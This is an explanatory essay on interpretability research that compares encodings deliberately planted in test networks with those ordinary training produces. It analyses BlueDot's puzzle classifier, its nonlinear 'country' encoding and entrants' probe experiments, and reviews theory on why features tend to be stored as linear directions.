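# Planted nonlinear encodings and the encodings neural networks learn unaided

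## Linear and nonlinear ways for a network to store a feature

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. Its tools are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what an ordinary network contains. One way to test a tool is to build a model with known contents and see whether the tool finds them. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, provided such a model with its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The model is a small text classifier that stores seven features in the usual form and an eighth in an unusual one, which entrants had to identify and describe.

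If a tool misses the eighth feature, which the builders made hard to read, that may be no reason to distrust the tool on models that nobody designed that way. It depends on whether ordinary training also produces such encodings, and how often. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that what a method finds in synthetic transformers, another family of test models, may not carry over to naturally trained ones. The question is difficult partly because people in the field use "nonlinear" to mean at least three different things.

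### Activations, layers and training

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, which researchers treat as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a food". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, for example 1 if the text mentions a food and 0 otherwise. Because the function depends only on the text, one can ask whether the activation at any layer of any network encodes it, and in what form.

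A typical layer turns an activation h into a new one by the rule h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Each entry of Wh is a weighted sum of the entries of h. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry of Wh + b with zero. Without this step, a single layer could do the work of two successive ones, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

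Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent. It starts from random values, measures the network's error on examples (the loss, L), and moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. Neither rule refers to features, so the form a feature takes inside the network is a by-product of training.

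Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ). Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions. MLP is a small network with one hidden layer that works on each position separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention's addition. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and every addition since. After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the final stream entry by entry with each of these vectors, sums the products to get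 a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Readouts and probes

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·a + c, used either as a score or compared with a threshold. The threshold divides activation space along a flat boundary, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Within the network, each row of W computes a linear readout of the previous layer, and so does each token's vector in the unembedding.

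A linear probe is such a readout fitted from outside the network by a researcher. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, adjusts w and c to predict those labels as well as possible, and then tests the probe on new inputs. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network or a curved function (one with squared terms, say) fitted for the same purpose. A common score for either is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

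The usual way to look for a nonlinear encoding is to fit a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to the same activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a high score for the linear probe as a sign of a linear encoding and a large gap in favour of the nonlinear probe as a sign of a nonlinear one, but both inferences need caution.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that if a nonlinear probe can approximate any function, a positive result may reflect the probe more than the activation. A large enough probe could even decide from the raw text whether a food comes up, yet nobody would say the text has a food feature. So a gap between the probes shows that the information is there in some form, but not that the network uses it, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate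 claim. Testing that claim requires an intervention that changes the supposed encoding inside the network, to see whether the output changes to match.

A linear probe's success shows that a linear readout of a feature exists, but not how the network stores that feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes two quite different possibilities consistent with this success. The activation may consist mainly of a few directions that carry the features in question. Or it may be a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, from which a weighted sum can recover almost any smooth quantity, even though most of the variation in the activation is unrelated to that quantity.

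### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear encoding stores a feature along a direction, or in a linear subspace such as a plane, so that a linear readout recovers it. In a nonlinear encoding, the feature is present in the activation but no linear readout recovers it. Lee and colleagues define the linear case formally. For a given model, layer, feature, set of inputs, error measure and tolerance ε, the feature is linearly represented if there is a linear readout, with weights W and bias b, whose average error over those inputs is at most ε. Whether a feature meets this definition may depend on any of these choices, so a claim such as "this model stores food linearly" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the data.

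The idea that networks favour this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised it with the wording that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature i has direction W_i and is active with strength x_i, the activation is the sum of x_i·W_i over all features. The paper also made "superposition" a standard term for a network storing more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular.

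Under superposition, it starts to matter whether "linear" describes how features are stored or how they are read out, and Garg and colleagues define the two separately. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature strengths times vectors, as in the formula above. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength, to within a small error. This product equals the sum, over all features j, of x_j times (b_i·a_j), where a_j is the direction of feature j. Every term with j different from i is interference. If many features are active together and their directions overlap, the interference can overwhelm the signal, so that a weighted sum no longer recovers a feature that was stored by addition. Under the definition based on readouts, that feature has a nonlinear encoding.

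Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features that networks use are linear directions. In the strong version, all of them are, "or the vast majority". Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Smith also warned that finding many linear features is not necessarily strong evidence for the strong version, because researchers may pick out examples that fit a model and then assume they are typical of how a network handles information. In a later review of the essay, Smith said that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", and that far fewer people by then held the strong view.

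Lee and colleagues leave out the qualifier about the vast majority of features. Their strong version of the linear hypothesis covers all features, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Their weak version covers only some features, so a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of them. Neither version is much help to someone who has a result on a test model and needs to know how common nonlinear encodings are, and in which sorts of network. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right but leaves open how common nonlinear encodings are.

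### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

**No linear readout recovers the feature.** Take one direction in activation space, and let the activation's component along it be −3, −1, 1 or 3, each equally often. The sign carries one feature: it is positive when the text is a question. The size carries another: it is 3 when the text mentions a food and 1 when it does not. Nothing else in the activation bears on either. A linear probe recovers the question feature perfectly. For food, a positive example scores 3 or −3, which is above both negative examples half the time and below both the other half, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Squaring the component gives 9 against 1, and the AUC rises to 1. (A threshold at 2 would still sort three of the four values correctly. Accuracy alone can make a probe of this sort look half successful.)

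This example uses a magnitude code for food, in which the size of a component carries the feature and its direction and sign do not. *One axis and two features*, one entrant's account of the BlueDot puzzle, describes a code of this type. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports onion codes in small recurrent networks. An onion code is a magnitude code that adds several items together at different scales, so one must read off the largest first.

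Describing the features differently can make the nonlinearity disappear. "Mentions a food in a question" corresponds to a component above 2, and "mentions a food outside a question" to a component below −2, so a linear readout can detect either one. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that even a nonlinear construction can be viewed as a linear one with more exotic features. Anyone claiming that an encoding is nonlinear therefore has to specify the feature first, ideally one that the network's task gives some reason to care about.

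Some features need several dimensions because their values do not fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle in a plane of activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give evidence of such circular features in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They require a multidimensional feature to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. This requirement excludes separate features that together take two dimensions, such as latitude and longitude. They call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

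A linear probe can still detect a single day in this encoding. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the weight vector points at Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore isolates Wednesday. Two linear readouts together give the whole position on the circle. A single linear cut fails only when the grouped days are not consecutive, as with Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the rest. That grouping is a different feature with its own nonlinear encoding.

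Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), admitted that the wording in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. By linear, Olah meant that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. A circular feature can satisfy both conditions, and any single property chosen in advance, as in probing, still corresponds to a direction. Olah considered linearity the deeper claim. Most interpretability work would need little change if features had several dimensions, but if addition and scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret weights.

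A layer can store a feature linearly even when the feature is a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose the input is two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the feature is "exactly one of them is 1". Thresholding a weighted sum of the two inputs cannot compute this feature. But if a layer has two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then the first unit minus twice the second equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The feature therefore lies along a direction in the layer's activation, and a linear probe on that layer scores an AUC of 1. Elhage and colleagues expect nearly all interesting features to be like this. Their hypothesis assumes linearity only in the step from features to activation.

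Of the three cases, only an encoding that no linear readout can recover will defeat a linear probe. People often cite circles and complicated functions of the input as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Circles do count against the version that requires each feature to occupy a single dimension, but neither case is evidence that networks store features in ways linear probes can't read.

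### Where the form of an encoding comes from

Encodings also differ in how their form is determined. In some cases, the builder sets the weights or the geometry directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes tools that compile a simple program into the weights of a network that carries it out exactly. Tracr, the best known, does this for transformers. These networks are not trained, so the compiler's rules determine the form of each encoding. A builder can also set only part of a network, for example by using a formula to write one feature into a few entries of one layer and training the remaining layers around it.

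Alternatively, the builder trains the network but adds a term to the loss, so that gradient descent minimises L_task + λ·L_shape, where L_shape penalises departures from the wanted internal structure and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a method of this kind to train transformers whose internal computation matches a causal model chosen beforehand. A further constraint keeps the parts outside the intended mechanism from affecting the output. The paper describes the resulting networks as semi-synthetic and more realistic than Tracr's compiled networks. Gradient descent did find these weights, but under a loss that rewarded the chosen structure independently of task performance.

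An encoding of either sort is called a planted encoding. It proves that a network can store a feature in that form and still perform its task, but it doesn't show whether training would ever produce that form unaided.

A counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis must come from unaided training, meaning gradient descent on the task alone, with no term or constraint that prescribes the form of an encoding. Weight decay is allowed because, although it favors some forms over others, it applies to all weights alike and doesn't target any feature. The distinction is less clear when the researcher chooses the task or the size of the network. A layer with very few dimensions, or a task that demands exact recall of a long sequence, may make an unusual encoding almost unavoidable. Such training is still unaided, and an encoding that emerges from it is a real counterexample, but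 how closely it resembles anything in a large language model depends on whether such a model is ever under the same pressure.

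## How nonlinear encodings are planted in test models

Some test networks are designed by hand instead of trained, such as the puzzle network in Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*. BlueDot trained its puzzle network, which makes a good main case because so many people have analyzed it. BlueDot lists more than a hundred correct submissions, and several entrants published their measurements. The puzzle's last task was to train a network with an even stranger encoding, so some entrants also recorded how much work it takes to plant one.

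The entrants had an easier job than someone auditing an ordinary model. They had labels for all eight features, knew which layer to look at, and knew that exactly one feature in it was unusual.

### The network and the layer

The network has two parts. The first is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small pretrained transformer that turns a sentence into one vector per token. Averaging those vectors gives 384 numbers for the whole sentence. BlueDot froze the transformer's weights while training the second part, a plain five-layer network with a ReLU after each layer except the last. The last layer produces eight scores, and a sigmoid turns each score into a probability.

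Each probability corresponds to one yes-or-no question about the text: whether it contains a number, is phrased as a question, mentions a color, a food, a country, a person or a body part, or has positive sentiment. A text can get more than one yes. For example, "Did Anna eat rice in Peru?" should get a yes for question, person, food and country. The network answers each of the eight questions correctly more than 95% of the time.

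The layer has 64 neurons, so each sentence becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space. One entrant places the layer after the second ReLU and another after the third. The confusion seems to come from the label "hidden 2" in the puzzle's diagram, because the hidden layers are numbered from zero. The network has five sets of weights. Two follow the layer, one leading to hidden 3 and one to the eight outputs, so three come before it and the layer is the output of the third ReLU.

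### Ruling out simpler explanations

One entrant trained a linear and a nonlinear probe for each feature on the 64 numbers. The linear probe was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and the nonlinear probe was a small network with one hidden layer. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing, while the nonlinear probe reached 0.987.

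The gap exists only at this layer, the third ReLU. One team of entrants also probed the neighbouring layers. Their linear probe identified country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier, 43% at the third ReLU and 96% one layer later, so the next layer makes country linearly readable again.

Before looking at the geometry, the entrant with the two probes checked whether country might be a by-product of other features. For example, if a text counted as mentioning a country exactly when it mentioned either a food or a person but not both, the network could store food and person linearly and combine them in a later layer. The entrant compared country with three combinations of each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features: both, at least one, and exactly one. The best of the 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2% of the time, which is what chance would give. Combinations of three or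 more features remain possible, but nothing in the labels suggests one.

A plot of the activations along their main directions of variation then showed that sentences mentioning a country lay nearer the middle of the cloud and the others nearer the edge. The entrant tried two simple versions of this idea, one of which computed the average position of each class and assigned every sentence to the nearer average. This was right 49.5% of the time, and the entrant concluded that the country sentences have no common centre. The result does not justify that conclusion, because the points equally distant from two fixed positions form a flat boundary, which makes the test itself a linear readout. It fails whenever the two averages nearly coincide, as they would if the country sentences formed a tight ball inside a shell of the others.

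The other version used the length of the activation vector. Ranking sentences by vector length gave an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the order reversed, so sentences that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. But length combines all 64 dimensions, and most of those vary for reasons unrelated to country. If distance from the centre mattered in only a few directions, length would be expected to give a partial signal like this one.

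To find those directions, the entrant fitted a quadratic probe. It computes a score

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix that weights the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates. On all 64 coordinates such a probe would have 2,144 weights besides the constant. The entrant therefore kept only the eight directions in which the activations vary most, which cuts the number to 44. The AUC rose to 0.973. Two directions alone gave 0.86, and about twelve gave 0.99.

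The matrix A also gives the shape of the boundary. Rotating the coordinates can turn xᵀAx into a sum of terms λᵢ(qᵢ·x)², where the qᵢ are perpendicular axes and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. A negative eigenvalue means the score for country falls as a sentence moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. The eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. Seven are negative, as they would be for a ball in a shell, but the first is more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. The first eigenvalue's axis alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.944.

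The direction was close to one the network already used. The entrant compared it with the directions that linear probes had found for the other seven features. Its cosine with the food direction was 0.87, an angle of about 29 degrees, and no other cosine exceeded 0.39 in absolute value. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.12, so the smaller overlaps with number and sentiment are probably real too. The entrant then replaced the quadratic probe with the square of each sentence's component along the food direction. This predicted the country feature with an AUC of 0.976, with small values indicating that the feature was present.

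Mentions of food and country were almost independent in the data. Of 1,500 sentences, 365 mentioned both, 368 neither, 386 only a food and 381 only a country. So the network was not relying on a tendency of foods and countries to occur together.

### Four levels on one axis

The four-value example from the first section can be fitted to this network. Let x be the component along the food axis:

| x | Food | Country |
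|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| +1 | yes | yes |
| +3 | yes | no |

The sign of x encodes food, and its distance from zero encodes country. As before, a linear probe for country has an AUC of 0.5. The best single threshold (−2, for example) still classifies three of the four levels correctly, which gives 75% accuracy if the levels are equally common.

The entrants' linear probes did not even reach 75%, because logistic regression minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of errors. In the example, the effects of −3 and +3 on the weight of x cancel exactly, as do those of −1 and +1, so the best weight is zero and every sentence gets a probability of one half. In real data a slight imbalance moves the weight off zero, and the threshold can land almost anywhere, so the probe may get three levels right, or two, or only one. Accuracies a little below one half, such as the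 team's 43%, are therefore unsurprising.

A little algebra shows what the axis holds. Write f = +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if it does not, and k = +1 or −1 for country in the same way. Then all four rows of the table satisfy

x = 2f − f·k.

The product f·k is +1 when the text mentions both a food and a country or neither, and −1 when it mentions exactly one. So x is a weighted sum of f and f·k, with no term for k alone. Multiplying by f gives f·x = 2 − k, which is linear in k. The team that probed the neighbouring layers did much the same with the real activations. Among sentences that mention a food, they took the axis that separates those that also mention a country from those that don't. They multiplied each activation's component along this axis by the sign for food, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 43% to 93%.

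Taking "both or neither" as the feature would make the encoding linear, but the task asks only for country.

The next layer can recover the feature with only two neurons, which compute ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1). Their outputs add up to 2 at either outer level and to 0 at either inner one, so a weighted sum of them gives country. A linear probe can therefore fail completely at one layer and succeed at the next.

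### One axis or two

A prize-winning entrant described the same encoding as a dartboard. The entrant trained a small network to predict country from a few learned weighted sums of the 64 numbers. One sum gave 94.7% accuracy, and two gave 97.3%, slightly more than a probe on all 64 numbers. On a plot of the two sums, sentences that mention a country lay in a central region and the rest lay farther out. The direction from the centre predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but predicted country no better than chance.

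The two descriptions are compatible, because a dartboard seen edge-on is a line with the bullseye in the middle. The second eigenvalue of the quadratic probe, −2.58, is too large to ignore, so in the probe's coordinates the boundary around the country sentences would be an ellipse, about 1.8 times as long in the second direction as in the first. The probe reads country mostly along the food axis, but the claim that all the information about country lies on that axis is a little too strong. Under either description this is a magnitude code, and the four-level example is a slice through it.

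To test whether the network itself reads country this way, the prize-winning entrant moved activations within the plane while leaving the other 62 dimensions alone. Moving sentences without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer on country 82.1% of the time, and moving sentences with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in at most 1.2% of cases. Replacing every sentence's position in the plane with the average position cut accuracy on country to 50.1%, so the layer holds no other copy that the network can use.

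The entrant also ran a check that used no probe, computing for each sentence the direction in which a small change to the 64 numbers would alter the network's country score fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in those directions. The plane they define overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.76, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Planes from weaker probes scored only about 0.33. A probe can thus predict a feature quite well even when its plane differs from the plane the network uses.

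The same entrant also found that the third ReLU deletes the linear copy of country. Just before this ReLU, a linear probe still reads country well, but it relies almost entirely on 53 of the 64 neurons. A linear probe was 98.1% accurate on those 53 alone and 47.6% accurate on the other 11. The values of the 53 neurons are negative for nearly every sentence, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The dartboard is present both before and after the ReLU, with distance from its centre predicting country with 93.1% accuracy before and 94.8% after.

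The linear copy in the 53 neurons is unsurprising, since country is linear one layer earlier and weighted sums of that layer tend to inherit it. An explanation is needed for why so many neurons are nearly always off, and why the remaining 11 hold the other seven features linearly but contain no linear trace of country. The first entrant thought the network had put food and country on one axis to save space. That seems unlikely, because even 11 working neurons are enough to give each of eight features its own direction.

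### Two geometries that entrants chose in advance

For the puzzle's last task, some entrants picked a shape and then forced a network to store a feature in it. Their accounts show which parts of the network and the loss a builder has to change to do this.

The team that had multiplied by the sign for food also planted a ring encoding for sentiment. It kept BlueDot's five-layer design but set aside two dimensions of the change between the third and fourth hidden layers, v = h3 − h2. Training pushed sentences with positive sentiment onto a circle of radius 1 in those dimensions and the others to its centre. The team spread the positive sentences evenly around the circle, so that their angle was unrelated to any label. It also set the last layer's weights on the two dimensions to zero, so that no other feature's output could use them, and had the network read sentiment from the radius. In the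 trained network, positive sentences lay at a radius of about 0.87 and the rest at about 0.02, and accuracy on sentiment stayed above 90%.

A linear probe cannot fully separate the classes because the ring's average position is the centre, where the negative sentences lie. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for both classes, so no threshold can put them entirely on opposite sides. The AUC is 0.5, as on the food axis, but a threshold just to one side of the centre classifies all the negative sentences and half the positive ones correctly, which gives 75% accuracy if the classes are equally common. The team's linear probe on the two dimensions was 32% accurate.

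The team described this encoding as invisible to linear tools at every step of the computation, but its measurements support that claim only for the two dimensions it had set aside. A linear probe could still read sentiment from each full hidden layer and from the full 64-dimensional change between layers. The model still held a linear copy of sentiment alongside the added ring.

The team moved the ring into two dimensions of the third hidden layer itself and tried to remove the linear copy by pulling the average activations of positive and negative sentences together. The radius then predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer still reached 93%.

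Another entrant used three of the 64 neurons in the third hidden layer to encode the country feature, and tried two shapes. In one, country sentences lie on a small sphere and the others on a larger sphere around it. In the other, both classes lie in a tube around a helix, with the country sentences closer to the tube's central curve. Both shapes encode the feature in distance rather than direction. The helix had a single turn because the later layers could not reliably decode one with three.

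Part of the shape comes from the network's structure. The network predicts coordinates such as an angle, a height and a radius, and a fixed formula converts them into the values of the three neurons, so that every sentence lands somewhere in the permitted region. The formula does not determine where in that region each class goes. For this the entrant added terms to the loss, one batch of changes at a time, and measured the results. The figures for the sphere were:

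| What training included | Country from the radius in the three neurons (AUC) | Country from a linear probe on all 64 neurons (AUC) | Change in the country score when the three neurons are edited | Mean AUC of the eight outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, task loss only | 0.202 | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| Term spreading sentences over the whole shape | 0.559 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| Terms placing each class at its own radius | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.996 |
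| Terms making later layers use the shape and suppressing linear copies | 1.000 | 0.574 | 3.08 | 0.980 |

The term in the second row uses optimal transport. It draws a set of sample points from the target shape, pairs them with the sentences in a batch so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and penalises the mismatch that remains. Because every sample point must be paired, the sentences cannot all cluster in one part of the shape. The third row does the pairing separately for each class, and further terms penalise any sentence at the wrong radius.

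By the third row the shape is essentially perfect, but editing the three neurons to resemble a country sentence or a non-country sentence barely changes the country score, because the later layers still read country from the other 61 neurons. A researcher who fitted only a nonlinear probe to the three neurons would have found the sphere without learning that the network barely uses it.

The entrant added a loss term that swapped in typical positions from each class and required the country score to rise or fall accordingly while the other seven scores stayed the same. A separate training step adjusted only the last layers to read the shape. Other loss terms, including a penalty on any single neuron whose value correlated with country, weakened the linear copies.

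After one more round of suppression aimed at the 61 remaining neurons, setting the three chosen neurons to zero cut the AUC for country to 0.53 for the sphere and 0.57 for the helix. With those three neurons intact, both networks still predicted country almost as well as before, but the mean AUC over the eight outputs fell to 0.967 for the sphere and 0.958 for the helix. A linear probe on the whole layer still scored about 0.6 for both shapes, so country is not as completely hidden from linear probes in these networks as it is in BlueDot's.

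### How BlueDot produced its encoding

BlueDot has not documented how it made its puzzle model represent features nonlinearly. In its description of the puzzle, BlueDot says only that it trained the model to predict the eight features, and that "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations. Ours doesn't." None of the posts listed on BlueDot's blog from April to November 2026 is about how the organisers made the model.

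At least three procedures could explain what the entrants measured. BlueDot may have specified the shape of the encoding, as the builders of the ring and the sphere did. It may have penalised only linear readability at the third ReLU and let training determine the shape, as the prize-winning entrant suspected. Or it may have trained many networks on the task alone and picked one that happened to store country in an unusual way.

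Only the third case would involve an encoding learned through unaided training and count against the strong linear representation hypothesis, though the encoding might be a rare exception.

One way to help decide between them would be to train the same network several times with the task loss alone and fit a linear probe for country at the third ReLU each time. None of the entrants discussed here reports doing this. The entrant who built the sphere and the helix first trained the plain five-layer network, but reported only its task performance, not how it stored country.

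Two of the entrants' networks come close to providing the missing comparison. The network in the first row of the table above was trained only on the task loss. The fixed formula restricted three neurons and left the other 61 free. A linear probe on the layer had an AUC of 0.9996 for country, and 0.9997 in the helix version. The network with the ring had a prescribed shape for sentiment but none for country, and a linear probe could also read all eight features at every hidden layer.

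These are only a few training runs, and each network had some constraint that BlueDot's may not have had. Still, the networks encoded country linearly whenever nobody applied pressure against it. The ring team did apply such pressure when it tried to rebuild BlueDot's encoding, and still failed. A linear trace of country remained in the layer, and stronger pressure to remove it ruined the layer for the other features too. The third history, in which ordinary training produced the encoding by chance, therefore looks the least likely.

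## Why ordinary training favours storing features as directions

When the entrants trained their networks without pressure against linear storage, a linear probe could read country. A few training runs are limited evidence, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect the same of other networks. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the arithmetic of the next layer, the way gradient descent shapes a language model's output vectors, and the architecture of transformers. All of these explanations depend on what uses the feature next, so they apply much more to some layers than to others.

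### What the next layer can use

Elhage and colleagues note that most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it directly by putting weight on that direction. For example, suppose k is 1 if a text mentions a country, p is 1 if it mentions a person, and each is 0 otherwise. A neuron can respond only to texts that mention both by computing ReLU(k + p − 1).

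Now suppose the network stores country in the size of a component x, as in the four-level example, where x is −1 or 1 with a country and −3 or 3 without one. No single neuron in the next layer can pick out country from x, because a neuron's output can only rise or only fall as x increases. The network needs two neurons, and country becomes available only when a later layer adds their outputs.

The network also has to write the code, which takes more than a weighted sum. With food f and country k each equal to +1 or −1, the component is x = 2f − f·k, and a weighted sum of f and k cannot produce the product f·k. The previous layer can compute it with two ReLU neurons, because f·k = |f + k| − 1 and |f + k| = ReLU(f + k) + ReLU(−f − k). The magnitude code therefore needs two extra neurons to write and two to read, and it frees one dimension. That dimension is of little use in a layer with dimensions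 to spare, so such a code is unlikely, but it needs so few extra neurons that this argument doesn't rule it out.

An appendix by Elhage and colleagues works through a more ambitious code, which squeezes two numbers u and v, each between 0 and 1, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zu⌋ + v)/Z

Here Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 3, u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, t is (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Multiplying t by 3 recovers 1.2. The whole part, 1, places u between one third and two thirds, and the remainder, 0.2, is exactly v. If u and v are uniformly random, guessing that u is in the middle of its third gives a total mean squared error of 1/108. Keeping only one of the two numbers, or only their average, gives a total error of 1/12, nine times as much.

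Rounding down involves sudden jumps, which a ReLU network can only approximate with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that the code still beat the linear alternatives when the slopes were fairly wide, but they estimated that writing and reading it would take 36 neurons. They also expected the code to be hard to learn by gradient descent, because the slopes need fine tuning and the encoder and decoder have to match. For sparse (rarely active) features, they thought superposition would save space more efficiently, though they called this an intuition. They thought nonlinear compression might be worthwhile if a model had to carry information through many layers before using it.

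Apart from the point about fine-tuning, these are claims about which finished network would be efficient. They do not show that gradient descent finds the efficient network.

### How gradient descent aligns a language model's output vectors

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study the training process directly. They assume that hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "male", determine the next token. Each combination of concepts has its own token, so one can work out the concepts from the token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

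In this setting, the language model has a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each token c. The probability of c after d is proportional to exp(f(d)·g(c)), as at the output of a transformer. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if changing that concept alone always moves the vector in the same direction. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" should be parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

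Their first result concerns log-odds. Take two tokens c and c′ that differ only in gender, and let Δ = g(c) − g(c′). When one divides their probabilities in the same context, the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

ln[p(c|d) / p(c′|d)] = f(d)·Δ.

Suppose the model has learned the same log-odds of male against female for every such pair, in every context that leaves gender open. Then all the difference vectors have the same dot product with each of those f(d). They therefore have the same projection onto the subspace that the f(d) span.

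The supposition is true if the concepts are independent, but concepts in real language rarely are. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that if a concept depends directly on n others, its difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, again after a projection. A concept that depends directly on three others could therefore take up to eight dimensions rather than a single direction.

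Their second result therefore relies on gradient descent instead of independence. Consider two contexts, one that fixes only that the concept is present and one that fixes only that it is absent, with vectors f₁ and f₀. The model should make "king" far likelier than "queen" after the first and far less likely after the second. For a pair of tokens with difference Δ, the simplified loss is

exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

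This loss approaches zero as Δ·f₁ grows and Δ·f₀ becomes more negative, but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening Δ. An earlier theorem about classifiers shows that the direction of Δ converges to the max-margin direction, the one that makes the smaller of Δ·f₁ and −Δ·f₀ as large as possible for a given length of Δ. If f₁ and f₀ are equally long, this is the direction of f₁ − f₀. The starting value of Δ affects its direction less as Δ grows. Since the loss for "king" and "queen" uses the same f₁ and f₀ as the loss for "man" and "woman", both differences converge to the same direction, and the cosine between them tends to 1.

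The theorem assumes fixed context vectors and covers only the part of the loss that concerns one concept. It requires f₁ and f₀ to differ. Strictly, they must also not point the same way, or no Δ could have a positive product with one and a negative product with the other. A further theorem covers the case where both sets of vectors are trained together, starting out perpendicular and equally long, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly are. Δ then also aligns with f₁ − f₀, so the same direction comes to represent the concept in both contexts and tokens.

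This model has no hidden layers. In both the theorems and the accompanying simulations, each context and each token has its own adjustable vector. The results therefore apply only to a language model's final activation and its unembedding, and don't show how the middle layers store information.

In the simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained the vectors to predict them. Difference vectors for the same concept aligned despite this dependence, with an average cosine of 0.97 to 1 for tokens and 0.97 to 0.99 for contexts. They aligned nearly as well when training included only some of the possible contexts, but less well when some combinations of concepts were also missing from the data. In that last case, with twelve concepts, the cosine was 0.90 for tokens and 0.55 for contexts, which Jiang and colleagues thought might partly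 reflect too little training. Real vocabularies resemble this case, since most combinations of concepts have no word of their own.

Alignment was much weaker in LLaMA-2, a real language model. In one test, Jiang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two and compared the difference between their context vectors with the difference between the vectors of the differing words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The cosine for matching pairs is positive, as predicted, but it corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees. Jiang and colleagues mention the complexity of natural language and the possibility that some concepts need several dimensions as possible reasons, and they still regard the partial alignment as strong support for the theory, which seems generous. The simulations show that this mechanism can produce directions,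 but the LLaMA-2 results give little indication of how much of the linearity in real models it explains.

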